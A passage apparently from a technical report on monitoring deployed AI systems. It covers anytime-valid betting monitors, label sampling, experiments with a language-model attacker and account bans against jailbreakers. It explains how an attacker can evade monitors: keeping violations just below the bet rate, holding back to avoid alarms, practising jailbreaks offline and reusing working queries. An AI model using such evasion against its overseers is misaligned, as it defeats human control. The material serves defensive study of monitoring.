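Ville's inequality then bounds the probability that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ by $\alpha$, as *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) explains. When $1/\alpha$ is 20, the bound is 5%, however often the company checks. The exchanges don't have to be independent, because the calculation uses only the chance of a miss given the earlier exchanges. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies this property to auditors who choose each question based on earlier answers and stop when they like. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown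 Shift* (2025) uses it to check whether a deployed model's threshold still keeps errors below a limit as the data change.

A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee detection. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives the extreme case of a gambler who never stakes anything and so never raises an alarm, false or true. A poorly chosen bet can also fail. A gambler who bets on a miss rate of 1% will lose money in the long run if the true rate is below about 0.39%, so an attacker who keeps it at 0.3%, three times the claimed limit, may never trigger an alarm. A long period without misses also makes a later rise harder to detect. After 1,000 exchanges without a miss, the gambler has about 0.0001 units left and would need six misses in quick succession to reach 20.

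Singh avoids depending on one bet by dividing the initial unit equally among $H$ bets on different rates, where $H$ is the planned number of tasks. With $p_0=0.1\%$ and 10,000 reviewed exchanges, this monitor must raise an alarm by the 30th miss at the latest, when the claim allows for an expected ten. The limit holds even if the attacker knows the rule and the current total. Singh's general formula for the excess is

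$$\sqrt{\tfrac12H\left(\ln\tfrac{H}{\alpha}+\tfrac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)}+1,$$

which gives more than 1,100 here. Testers should therefore compute the limit for rare misses directly from the alarm rule.

The monitor needs a correct label for every exchange it counts. A company that can't review everything can review suspicious exchanges more often and correct for it. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) does this by starting from a predicted label $m(x)$ for every item, with an average of $\mu$. When a reviewer finds the true label $Y$ of an item $x$ that is $r(x)$ times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, the estimate of the overall rate is

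$$Z=\mu+\frac{Y-m(x)}{r(x)}.$$

The expected value of $Z$ is the true rate even if the predictions are poor, though good predictions reduce its variation. The gambler then bets on $Z$. The company has to fix the sampling probabilities and the stake before it sees each label.

### Live monitoring and its cost

Singh ran the divided-bet monitor against a language model that controlled the attack and could see the rule and the current total. Each of the 48 deployments had 24 tasks. The monitor reduced violations per deployment from 12.00 to 3.81, a fall of 68%. A monitor with a single fixed bet allowed 4.71. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 deployments without an attack.

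An alarm shut the agent down permanently, and the average number of tasks it performed fell from 24.00 to 12.21. At the unmonitored rate of one violation every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 prevented violations can be attributed to the agent doing less work. The other 2.3 were probably prevented because the attacker held back to avoid an alarm.

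The monitors had less effect on short recordings. When Singh replayed attacked sequences of four tasks, which had averaged 2.00 violations, both monitors would have reduced the average only to 1.56. Violations have to occur before there is enough evidence for an alarm. That may be acceptable for small unauthorised transfers, but the alarm comes too late if a single answer contains a complete weapons recipe.

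A company is also unlikely to switch off a service with millions of users after one alarm. It could instead tighten the thresholds, which would cause more false blocks, or suspend only the suspicious accounts. Singh's limit on violations depends on a permanent stop, so it doesn't apply to these milder responses.

### Query limits and account bans

Bans limit how many attempts one attacker gets. Suppose that every attempt, whatever happened before, succeeds with probability at most $s$. If the company bans an account at its $b$-th blocked attempt, an attacker who hasn't yet succeeded has only $b$ attempts, however many queries the service would otherwise allow. With $A$ accounts, the chance of at least one success is at most

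$$1-(1-s)^{Ab}.$$

The next table uses a ban at the third block.

| Limit on success per attempt | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |

Justifying $s$ is the hard part because the attacker chooses the queries. If the false-pass rate is at most 0.1% and the density limit is $M=10$, then $s$ is 1% and the bottom row applies.

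The limit on $s$ fails when an attacker practises elsewhere. Someone can refine an attack on an open model or a copied classifier, where no company counts the failures, and then send the company a query that works the first time. The limit also fails after the first success, because the attacker can send variations of the working query, and an account whose queries all pass never reaches the third block. Anyone who uses a shared jailbreak has the same advantage. To stop these attacks, the company needs to review exchanges that passed, because a rule that counts blocks can't detect them.

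Bans can still considerably hinder attackers who have to search on the live service. Participants in the campaign against Anthropic's final system sent about 114 queries an hour on average, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. At that pace, the search would have needed about 3,400 queries. If 5% of them were blocked, the minimum for a participant to be counted, the attacker would have triggered about 170 blocks and used up about 57 accounts if each were banned after three blocks. This is a rough estimate, because the successful participant may have worked more slowly or triggered more blocks. Whether needing 57 accounts is a serious obstacle depends on how the company checks identities.

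Bans also affect ordinary users. At a false-block rate of 0.1%, a person who sends 1,000 harmless requests a year can expect one false block. If false blocks were independent, about 8% of such users would be blocked at least three times within the year and lose their accounts. The share would be much higher among people whose normal work resembles an attack, such as chemists or security researchers. Counting only blocks within the same week would spare nearly all casual users, but a patient attacker could then spread the attempts out.
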